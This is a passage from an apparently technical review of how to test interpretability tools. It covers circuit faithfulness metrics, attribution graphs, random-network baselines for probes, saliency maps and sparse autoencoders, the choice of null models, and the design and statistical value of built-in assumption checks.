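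Holding downstream components fixed corrected the ranking in this well-studied case, but it doesn't always help. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' automated search, fixing all the eligible components made the circuits worse on all three measures in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made circuits more specific to their task but less faithful.

### Stricter tests and random circuits

Even a score between 0 and 1 depends on how researchers run the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices, including whether to replace whole components or single connections, and whether the replacement values come from another prompt, an average or zero. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices. Seemingly minor changes to these choices shifted the scores of published circuits considerably,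 so a circuit that scores 0.9 in one paper may not outscore a circuit that scores 0.8 in another when both take the same test.

A strict test keeps only the connections in the circuit, while a looser and more common one keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that the looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

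Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- Equivalence: on individual prompts, the circuit should outperform the model about as often as the model outperforms the circuit.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of the remaining network should be unrelated to the full model's.
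- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers had added at random.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two were synthetic, in networks built to contain a known circuit, and both passed all three tests. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. The circuit for repeating earlier sequences passed independence and minimality, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for IOI and for choosing a year later than a given one failed all three tests. The failures are stronger evidence than the passes on equivalence and independence, because a circuit passes those two tests if they find no significant violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss one.

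In a more lenient test, however, the failed IOI and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. They seem to include both important and unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit and half of the later-year circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

Removing either of these two circuits by replacing its activations with corrupted ones changed the model's performance more than replacing every activation in the model. Replacing every activation gives $b'$, so for at least some prompts, the network without the circuit must have had a normalised score below 0 or above 2. Setting the activations to zero instead made the effect disappear, which suggests that the corrupted values caused it. A large drop in performance after removing a circuit is therefore not enough to show that the circuit is correct.

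Bayat Makou and colleagues' comparison with random circuits is larger but easier to pass. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models, for a task in which the model copies a word from earlier in a sequence. Every circuit outperformed all 100 random circuits with the same number of connections. But they chose the random circuits' connections without requiring them to form paths through the network, so many would not have been part of any complete path from input to output. Shi and colleagues built their random circuits from complete paths, which makes them harder to outperform.

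A circuit can also outperform random circuits without being unique. In the largest of the five models, which has 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits extracted using the same kind of data shared on average only about 38% of the connections found in either. The circuits still performed similarly, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that they represented different mechanisms. The toy network with two interchangeable nodes was non-identifiable in the same way. Some searches for causal alignments find structure even in untrained networks, and a comparison with random circuits doesn't test whether a circuit extraction method would too.

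### The unexplained share in attribution graphs

Some circuit methods include a measure of how much they fail to explain. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces parts of a language model with a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and predicts a layer's output from a small number of active features. It then draws an attribution graph showing how features influence each other and the output for a particular prompt.

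When the transcoder replaced those parts of an 18-layer model, the most likely next word was the same as the original model's in only about half of cases. These cases were harder than average because the test left out words that the original model had predicted with over 80% confidence. To study a specific prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the difference between each layer's true output and the transcoder's version. The corrected model then matches the original exactly, but this match is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

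Attribution graphs do at least show each piece of the correction as an error node, which influences later features and the output but has no explanation of its own. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making these graphs, calculates the influence of error nodes as well as that of features and input words, so a user can see when an apparently neat explanation depends on something the features don't capture.

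Two scores summarise the unexplained share. The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that travels entirely through features, and the completeness score is the share of influence on the graph's nodes that doesn't come directly from error nodes. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports an average replacement score of 0.53 and an average completeness score of 0.83 for two circuits that recall capital cities. The replacement score is lower because it counts a path only if every step avoids error nodes. If each step has an 83% chance of avoiding them, about 57% of three-step paths will avoid them entirely.

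Neither score covers everything that is missing. The graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain why the model takes information from some places and not others. In one example, the model completes an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects the attention patterns, in which case neither the features nor the error nodes would show its influence. Pruning also removes information. By default, it cuts the number of nodes about tenfold, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

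Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing a feature's strength in the original model and checking whether other features and the output responded as the graph predicted. The results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. This agreement is evidence for the graphs because it wasn't guaranteed, unlike the match between the corrected model and the original.

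## Comparisons with randomised networks and random baselines

A network with random weights has learned nothing. If a tool reports learned structure in such a network, the same report about a trained network is not evidence of learning. Researchers can test for this by running the tool on as many random networks as they like. The null model in this test is a whole network, whereas a control task randomises the labels and a random circuit randomises the choice of connections.

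Bayes' rule describes how much a positive report is worth:

$$\text{odds after the report} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{report} \mid \text{learned})}{\Pr(\text{report} \mid \text{not learned})}.$$

Suppose a tool reports a structure in 95% of the networks that learned it and in 90% of random networks. If someone thought a network was 50% likely to have learned the structure, a positive report should raise that estimate to about 51%. If the tool reported the structure in only 5% of random networks, a positive report should raise it to 95%.

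### The dead salmon

This test is modelled on a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues showed photographs to a dead salmon while scanning its brain. The salmon couldn't have reacted to them, so the apparent responses in some spots of the scan had to come from the analysis, which hadn't corrected for the number of spots it tested.

If 10,000 spots are unrelated to the photographs and each test has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about ten will pass anyway. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below the original threshold.

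*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately repeats the mistake of testing many correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons, using a BERT model with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, though the researchers don't expect them to survive a correction.

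A probe trained on the same random network also did better than guessing, and no correction for multiple tests removes that advantage. In the harder cases, like this one, the result is large compared with chance but not compared with a random network.

### Saliency maps that survive random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made the first well-known use of random networks to test an interpretability tool. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, working from the output back to the input. At each stage they computed saliency maps for the same photographs. A map meant to help people debug a model should change a lot as the model's learned weights are replaced.

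Maps based on the plain gradient changed when the network's weights were randomised, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, gave nearly the same map even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also gave nearly the same map.

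With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. But the signs of the attributions changed, so the correlation between the signed rankings fell to about zero almost immediately.

Both methods multiply by the input, which explains the pattern. Suppose three pixels have values 0, 0.2 and 1. Gradients of 3, −1 and 2 give attributions of 0, −0.2 and 2. Random gradients of −1, 2 and −1.5 give 0, 0.4 and −1.5. The signs of the nonzero attributions have flipped, but the brightest pixel still has the largest absolute attribution and the black one has zero. On images of handwritten digits with a black background, the shape of the digit is therefore visible in the attributions regardless of what the network has learned.

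Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. The maps from guided backpropagation looked very similar to the detector's output. For a network with one convolutional layer, they showed why edges appear. The gradient at a pixel depends on which units around it are active. The pattern of active units, and therefore the gradient, is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, whether the weights are random or trained.

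In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training data. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of each digit, so someone looking at the map could easily have mistaken it for an explanation of a working classifier.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes what these failures prove, because the results depend on the images. In a photograph of a single bird, a correct map and an edge map both highlight the bird. The researchers therefore built images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random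 network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that the results also depend on how the random weights are drawn.

These results are compatible with the original ones. Guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned when the image contains a second object that the network must ignore, and still be nearly useless for debugging a classifier on ordinary photographs. The original test shows that a method is insensitive to the model on the images tested, but not that it is insensitive on all images.

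### A p-value from random networks

Looking at pictures doesn't settle close cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a significance test. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the trained network's score, such as a probe's accuracy, and let $T_1, \dots, T_B$ be the scores from the same procedure on $B$ random networks. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

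where the symbol # counts the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one.

With 20 random networks, the trained network has to beat all of them to pass the 5% threshold. If it does, $\hat p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$. If one random network matches or beats it, $\hat p = 2/21 \approx 0.095$. The numerator counts the trained network itself plus any random networks that match or beat it. If training had made no difference to the score, each of the 21 networks would be equally likely to come first, so the trained one would do so by luck one time in 21. If the numerator left out the trained network, the p-value for beating all 20 would be zero, which would wrongly imply that this could not happen by luck.

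The test is valid for any number of random networks, but a small number limits how strong its result can be. With 100, the smallest possible p-value is $1/101 \approx 0.0099$. That is too large for testing twelve layers separately with a Bonferroni correction, where each layer needs a p-value of at most $0.05/12 \approx 0.0042$ and therefore at least 239 random networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with each random network's best layer needs fewer random networks, because it requires only one test.

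### Probes on a hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

For sentiment, researchers averaged BERT's activations over the words in each of 1,000 sentences and trained a linear probe at every layer to separate positive from negative film reviews. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained network. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks at the 5% threshold, which means that at each layer at least five of the 100 random networks did at least as well as the trained one.

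BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers and a test can easily miss a modest difference. But the usual comparison with guessing would have made every layer look like a success.

For part-of-speech tags, the researchers used 500 sentences and a separate activation for each word. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and only those layers did statistically better than the random networks.

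The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small language model. The researchers kept the model's trained embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input) and randomised only the layers above them. They scored the predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average location. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and the output of the last random layer still gave about 0.38.

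The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations. A difference of that many standard deviations can still be small in absolute terms, because random networks may differ very little from each other. If someone found an $R^2$ of 0.45 in a deep layer and concluded that the model had built a map of the world there, they would be attributing to that layer what was already in the embeddings.

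### Structure that comes from the input

A user of these probes can object that the probes did not fail, because random networks preserve real structure from their inputs and the probes found it.

This is correct, and for sentiment a short calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose each word $w$ has a random vector $e_w$ and appears $c_w$ times in a sentence of $n$ words. Ignoring word order, the average activation at the input is

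$$\bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_w c_w e_w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v \cdot \bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_w c_w\,(v \cdot e_w)$$

for a linear probe with weights $v$. The probe can learn a $v$ that gives "wonderful" a positive value and "terrible" a negative one. It then classifies reviews by counting words, which works fairly well. The random vectors only have to be different enough for the probe to tell the words apart.

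A layer of a BERT with random weights can contain information about sentiment, and a probe that detects it there is correct. The mistake is to infer that training put the information there. The random networks also show only that much of the information about parts of speech is already available from the words themselves, not that the trained layers lack it.

A claim about learning should be based on how much the trained network improves on the null model. But that improvement isn't necessarily all that training contributed. If a random network reaches 70% and a trained one 75%, the trained network may have added a little to the word counts, or it may have replaced them with a different representation that does only slightly better.

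### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose features people often treat as concepts a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they also trained SAEs on three random versions: one with the weights from before training, one with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one with such random weights but the trained embeddings. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent vector.

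They scored the features by automated interpretation. A language model read examples of text that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in new examples were the ones that activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance level.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work by Bricken and colleagues where these scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer networks. Researchers therefore have to run the comparison on the model they are studying, since a metric that works on a small network may fail on a large one.

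A random layer can preserve sparse structure for a simple reason. Suppose an input is a sum of a few active features, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The feature directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can recover them even if the layer has learned nothing. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which effect explains the results on language models.

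They did find a measure that separated trained from random networks. For each feature, they calculated how its activation was spread over different words,

$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w ,$$

where $p_w$ is the share of the activation that falls on word $w$. A feature that responds only to "river" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers. In the random versions it was generally lower and didn't rise, because the features mostly responded to one word or a few. A description such as "the word river" is easy to write and easy to check, so these simple features get good scores.

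High entropy alone isn't a sign of quality, since the noise control also had high entropy. A learned, abstract feature should both respond to many words and have a description that predicts when it responds.

Some domains may be less prone to this failure. Heap and colleagues mention a study in which Karvonen and colleagues used SAEs on chess-playing networks and found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because individual words already correspond to sparse, meaningful concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be sparse in the input.

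### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which contains the feature directions. One baseline fixed the decoder at random directions and trained the rest. Another fixed the encoder's weights at random values. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, let the directions change during training but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above.

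The table gives the results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept, with 0.5 as chance. Editing measures whether changing features can make the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris, such as which language people speak there.

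| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best baseline scored 0.87 on automated interpretation, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, so current metrics can't confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features.

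The conclusion about metrics is reasonable, but "match" overstates the result, because no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder came closest on probing but did badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across three layers in two language models, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even though each comparison had only three random seeds per SAE.

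The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a new component 0.6 times its length. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature, but training can raise this to about 0.6 by turning a soft-frozen direction towards the feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the similarity will almost never reach 0.8, but 0.6 may be enough for a feature to be useful. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner test of whether learned directions matter, and its scores for reconstruction and editing suggest that they do.

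Some of the editing results are uninformative for another reason. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact with how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing fails completely on the first measure and succeeds completely on the second, so it scores about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma, the fully trained SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. These scores are similar mostly because neither the trained SAE nor the baselines could edit the model.

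Synthetic data provide the strongest evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

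### Random errors of the same size

A random baseline can also test what an SAE leaves out. Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction degrades the model's performance more than adding a random error of the same size. This suggests that the missing part isn't harmless noise and that reconstruction error alone understates the damage.

If an SAE's errors do more harm than random errors, how much that suggests depends on how the random errors were chosen. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions and the rest of the network responds strongly to only 50 of them. An error in a completely random direction has on average 5% of its squared length in those 50 dimensions, so it does little damage. If the activations vary mostly within the same 50, the SAE's errors will tend to fall there too, and will do more harm than the random errors even if the SAE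 has lost nothing of special importance. Random errors that vary in the same directions as the activations would be a fairer comparison. The score for overlap between refusal and moral content had the same weakness.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Tools that intervene on a network might seem more reliable than probes and SAEs, which only read activations. With one such method, causal abstraction, researchers try to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm by intervening on the network and the algorithm and checking that both respond in the same way.

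In a task with two pairs of objects, the answer is "yes" if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm first works out whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. If both pairs are equal, the answer is "yes", but replacing the result for the first pair with the one from an input whose first pair is unequal changes the answer to "no".

To do the same in a network, researchers need to know where it stores the intermediate result. They train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of them to that result. They swap those coordinates between two inputs, convert back to activations and run the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

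Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, a perfect one exists for any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network, whatever the algorithm's intermediate steps. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible answer. The map can then identify the input from its activations, calculate the algorithm's intermediate result itself and store it in a coordinate. After a swap, it can convert the new coordinates into activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires, so the network only has to produce that answer.

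The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, which a random network normally doesn't, although *The Dead Salmons* describes it as a proof about random networks. The evidence about random networks comes from experiments. On the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues reached over 80% accuracy with a complex map on a small random network. On indirect object identification, the name-completion task, they reached close to 100% on random Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, but only the two largest could do the task once trained.

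In practice, the maps couldn't fit everything. One algorithm, which stores a copy of the first object, stayed at about 50% even with a complex map, probably because the map was too small. The near-perfect maps on the name task worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names that weren't in the training data, so an ordinary split into training and test data wouldn't have exposed the failure. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check on any alignment map.

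Using only linear maps reduces the problem. On the largest model, the accuracy of a linear map roughly followed the model's ability during training, whereas a complex map was near 100% from the start. But a linear map could miss a result that the network stores in a non-linear way, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex the map should be. Testing each kind of map on random networks can at least rule out some kinds. If a map reaches 100% on both a trained and a random network, its score on the trained network isn't evidence that training produced the algorithm.

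### Choosing a null model

A null model preserves some properties of the trained network and destroys others. The conclusions a researcher can draw from a comparison depend on which properties the null model preserves.

| What researchers randomise | What stays the same | What it means if the trained network scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Architecture and inputs | Training contributed to the score |
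| All layers except the embeddings | Architecture, inputs and trained embeddings | The trained layers add something to the embeddings |
| One block of layers | The rest of the network | That block contributes |
| Labels in the probe's data | The network and its activations | The activations contain information about the labels |
| Orientation of the activations | Distances and angles between activations | The result depends on particular neurons |

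The sentiment probe shows how much the choice of baseline matters. On a random BERT, the probe would pass a test with shuffled labels because the activations contain information about sentiment. The comparison with random weights reveals that training may not be responsible for the probe's success. In the place-name experiment, the null model kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison could show only whether training the layers above them mattered, not whether training mattered at all.

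Shuffling labels can mean shuffling the labels that a probe learns from while leaving the network unchanged, or training a new network on shuffled labels, as Adebayo and colleagues did. The second method tests whether a tool's output depends on what the network learned about the true labels, and it requires a full training run.

Some null models can't change a tool's result and so test nothing. Rotating all activations by a matrix $R$ doesn't affect a linear probe, because the probe can rotate its weights to match:

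$$(Rw) \cdot (Rh) = w \cdot h .$$

Rotating a network's activations doesn't change the accuracy of a linear probe retrained on them, so this comparison can't show whether the network learned the property. The same rotation is a strong test of the claim that single neurons correspond to concepts, because it mixes the neurons together while preserving all the information.

The size of the random weights also matters. In the larger Pythia models, some SAE measurements on the trained network were further from those on the network before training than from those on a network whose random weights matched the trained weights' mean and variance. Heap and colleagues suspect that this is because training changes the size of the weights. A tool that responded only to weight size could tell a trained network from an untrained one without detecting any concept. Matching the size rules out this explanation,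 so any remaining difference is better evidence of learned structure.

Researchers can also randomise the labels used to score an explanation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 metrics that measure how well a description such as "pet" fits a neuron. The researchers randomly deleted half of the labels marking where the concept appears, or added extra ones, and checked whether the score fell. Only five metrics passed both tests. One common method shows people the inputs that activate a neuron most and asks whether the description fits them. If a neuron responds to dogs and cats, "animal" fits those inputs as well as "pet" does, and both descriptions get a perfect score because nobody checks whether the neuron also responds to other animals, such as bears.

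## Designing assumption checks into a tool

Researchers found most of the failures described so far by running an extra experiment that the tool didn't include. They applied saliency methods to a random network, explained two versions of the same decision tree, or compared a model's performance on original and corrupted prompts. A tool's designers can build in such experiments so that each measurement comes with an assumption check, a test that can show that one of the measurement's assumptions is false.

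### From an assumption to a forbidden observation

To design a check, a developer states one assumption, identifies an observation that it rules out, and makes the tool look for that observation. Political scientists and economists do this when they run placebo tests. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* cites a definition of a placebo test as a search for an association that shouldn't exist if the study's assumptions are true.

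A circuit's normalised faithfulness score, for example, assumes that the corrupted prompt removes information the model needs, so the model should do worse on it than on the original. In one of the multiple-choice examples, the model did better on the corrupted prompt. A tool that compared performance on the two prompts would have rejected that question before computing any circuit score.

The forbidden observation is often in intermediate results that a tool would otherwise discard. Statisticians sometimes need an average over one distribution but have samples only from another. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions, but it works badly if a few samples carry most of the weight. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a curve to the largest ratios to estimate a number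 $k$, which is higher when extreme ratios are more common. When $k$ is below 0.5, the ratios have a finite variance. Between 0.5 and about 0.7, their smoothed version of the method still gives usable estimates. They recommend that software warn the user when $k$ is above 0.7, because the estimates are then unreliable. An estimate with $k = 0.9$ can look ordinary, so a user who sees only the estimate could miss the problem.

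### Six kinds of check

A range check tests whether a value falls within its theoretical limits. For example, the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a network with $d$ parameters must lie between 0 and $d/2$.

An identity check tests whether several values satisfy an equation, as SHAP's additivity check does.

An invariance check changes something that shouldn't affect the answer and runs the tool again. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and use it when nobody knows a program's correct output. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program returns the same value for 1.3 and for $\pi - 1.3$.

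The same idea works for the LLC. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and its loss is $(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, and the LLC is 0.5 at both. But the curvature of the loss is about 50 times greater at the second setting, along the only direction that has any curvature. With $n\beta = 25$ and a spring strength of $\gamma = 100$, the quadratic formula gives an estimate of 0.25 at (1, 1) and 0.49 at (10, 0.1). Both estimates are in the permitted range, but the difference between them shows that the spring is affecting the answer. The check would miss an error that affected both estimates equally, such as a bug that halved every result.

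An agreement check compares two estimators, or two runs of one estimator, that should give the same answer. Bayesian software does this with several sampling chains. If $W$ is the average variance within a chain and $B$ is the variance of the chains' averages, then for long chains

$$\hat R \approx \sqrt{\frac{W + B}{W}} .$$

If two chains settle around 0 and two around 3, each with a variance of 1, then the variance of the chain means is $B = 3$ and $\hat R = 2$. *How to Diagnose and Resolve Convergence Problems*, a guide for the widely used Bayesian program Stan, recommends running at least four chains and fully trusting the results only when $\hat R$ is below 1.01.

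For decades, this check relied on the traditional $\hat R$, which can miss large differences in the chains' spreads because $B$ is close to zero whenever their averages agree. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* and proposed a version based on ranks, which Stan now uses. Agreement is also weaker evidence when all the chains start in the same place. Stan's default starting points are widely dispersed, but LLC chains all start at the trained weights, so they can easily give the same wrong answer.

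A known-answer check runs the tool on a system whose correct result researchers already know. For the LLC, researchers use deep linear networks. In epidemiology, the known answer is often that there is no effect. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration*, compared treatments for depression and included ingrown nails as an outcome because they were confident that no depression treatment causes them. If the method found that one treatment led to more ingrown nails than another, it was biased.

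Researchers can deliberately break an assumption to see whether the tool's output changes or another check detects the fault. *LLMs Explain't* describes such a test of attention maps, which people use to see which words a model relates to each other. After the researchers shuffled the word vectors or added noise, the maps still looked linguistically structured, so someone judging them by eye would have missed the fault.

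The table gives a check for each family of tools, and a failure that would pass it.

| Tool | Assumption | Check | A failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC estimate | The weights are at a local minimum | Range: the estimate isn't negative | A saddle where the loss falls only gently |
| Integrated gradients | The path has enough steps | Identity: attributions sum to the change in output | An unsuitable baseline, or errors that cancel |
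| Shapley values for trees | The tool treats missing features consistently | Invariance: two equivalent trees get equal attributions | An error that affects both trees equally |
| Probe | The probe can't learn the task by itself | Known answer: accuracy on random labels is near chance | Information that is present but that the network never uses |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | The features don't depend on the random seed | Agreement: a second seed gives the same features | Features that come from the input and not from training |
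| Circuit score | Corruption removes information the task needs | Range: the model does worse on the corrupted prompt | A different circuit that scores equally well |
| Feature descriptions | The score depends on whether the description fits | Planted fault: another feature's description scores lower | A description that is slightly too broad |

### Known answers that mislead

A known-answer check is useful only if the test system is subject to the same errors as the real measurement. In epidemiology, *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a negative control that can detect bias. The treatment must not cause the control outcome, and the control outcome must share its sources of bias with the outcome under study. In a study of antidepressants and heart attacks, for example, if doctors tend to prescribe one drug to older patients,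 and older patients have more ingrown nails, then ingrown nails can reveal whether the study has corrected for age. They can't reveal bias from something that affects heart attacks but not nails.

Researchers can often easily build a small network with a known structure to test an interpretability tool. It is harder to ensure that the test results carry over to the models they want to study. For example, a sampler that is accurate on a deep linear network may fail on a language model whose loss landscape has a different shape.

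Even a suitable control can pass by accident. The review *Negative controls* warns that two biases in opposite directions can produce a result close to zero. It also points out that a control can fail for reasons that don't affect the main result, such as errors in measuring the control itself.

Some known-answer tests can't detect certain errors, even with more data. To test a Bayesian program, for example, researchers draw a true parameter value from the prior, the distribution that represents beliefs before seeing data. They simulate data from that value, run the program, and record where the true value ranks among the program's samples. If the program is correct, every rank is equally likely. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that earlier versions of this test could never catch a program that ignores the data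 and returns the prior. The true value and the samples then all come from the same distribution, so every rank is still equally likely.

Their solution is to rank the values by how well they fit the simulated data. The true value usually fits better than random draws from the prior, so a program that ignores the data now fails. Designers of other known-answer tests could likewise work out whether a tool that ignores its input would pass.

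### What a passed check is worth

The value of a pass depends on the check's detection rate (the share of invalid measurements it flags), its false alarm rate (the share of valid measurements it flags), and the share of all measurements that are invalid.

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 measurements, of which 300 are invalid, and a check flags 40% of the invalid measurements and 2% of the valid ones. It flags 120 invalid measurements and 14 valid ones, so a flag raises the chance that a measurement is invalid from 30% to about 90%. Of the 866 measurements that pass, 180 are invalid, so a pass lowers the chance only to about 21%.

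In general, if a share $\pi$ of measurements is invalid, the detection rate is $D$ and the false alarm rate is $F$, then

$$\Pr(\text{invalid} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi(1-D)}{\pi(1-D) + (1-\pi)(1-F)} .$$

In the example, invalid measurements make up less than 5% of those that pass only if no more than 36 of them pass alongside the 686 valid ones. The check therefore has to catch at least 264 of the 300 invalid measurements, or 88%.

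| Invalid before the check | Invalid after a pass, if $D$ = 40% | Invalid after a pass, if $D$ = 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 21% | 5% |
| 60% | 48% | 16% |

The failure rates in the first column are usually guesses. A user who doesn't know how often a tool fails can't calculate how likely it is to be working after it passes a check, but can still tell from the detection rate how much a pass should change their mind.

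Several weak checks can replace a strong one if they catch different failures. Five independent checks that each catch 40% of invalid measurements together catch $1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$ of them, and a measurement that passes all five has a 4% chance of being invalid. If all five catch the same 40%, that chance is above 20%. A range check on the LLC and a sign check on an influence function could easily overlap in this way, because both detect directions in which the loss falls, and strong smoothing can prevent both from detecting them.

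### Measuring the detection rate with planted faults

Real measurements aren't labeled as valid or invalid. To estimate a detection rate, researchers can plant faults in many runs and count the alarms. They can estimate the false alarm rate from the same runs without the faults.

Suppose a tool checks only that its LLC estimate isn't negative. To test the check, researchers plant faults in a network with an LLC of 50 and 50,000 training examples by moving its weights away from the minimum, which raises the loss by $\delta$. This lowers the estimate by about $4{,}600\,\delta$, making it negative only if $\delta$ exceeds 0.011. The check catches 89% of the faults if the researchers spread $\delta$ evenly between 0 and 0.1, but 46% if they spread it between 0 and 0.02. A detection rate therefore means little without a description of the planted faults, including their size.

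Testing a check on a small number of faults also leaves its detection rate very uncertain. A check with a true detection rate of 88% has about an 8% chance of catching 20 faults out of 20. The chance of a perfect score falls below 5% only with 24 or more faults.

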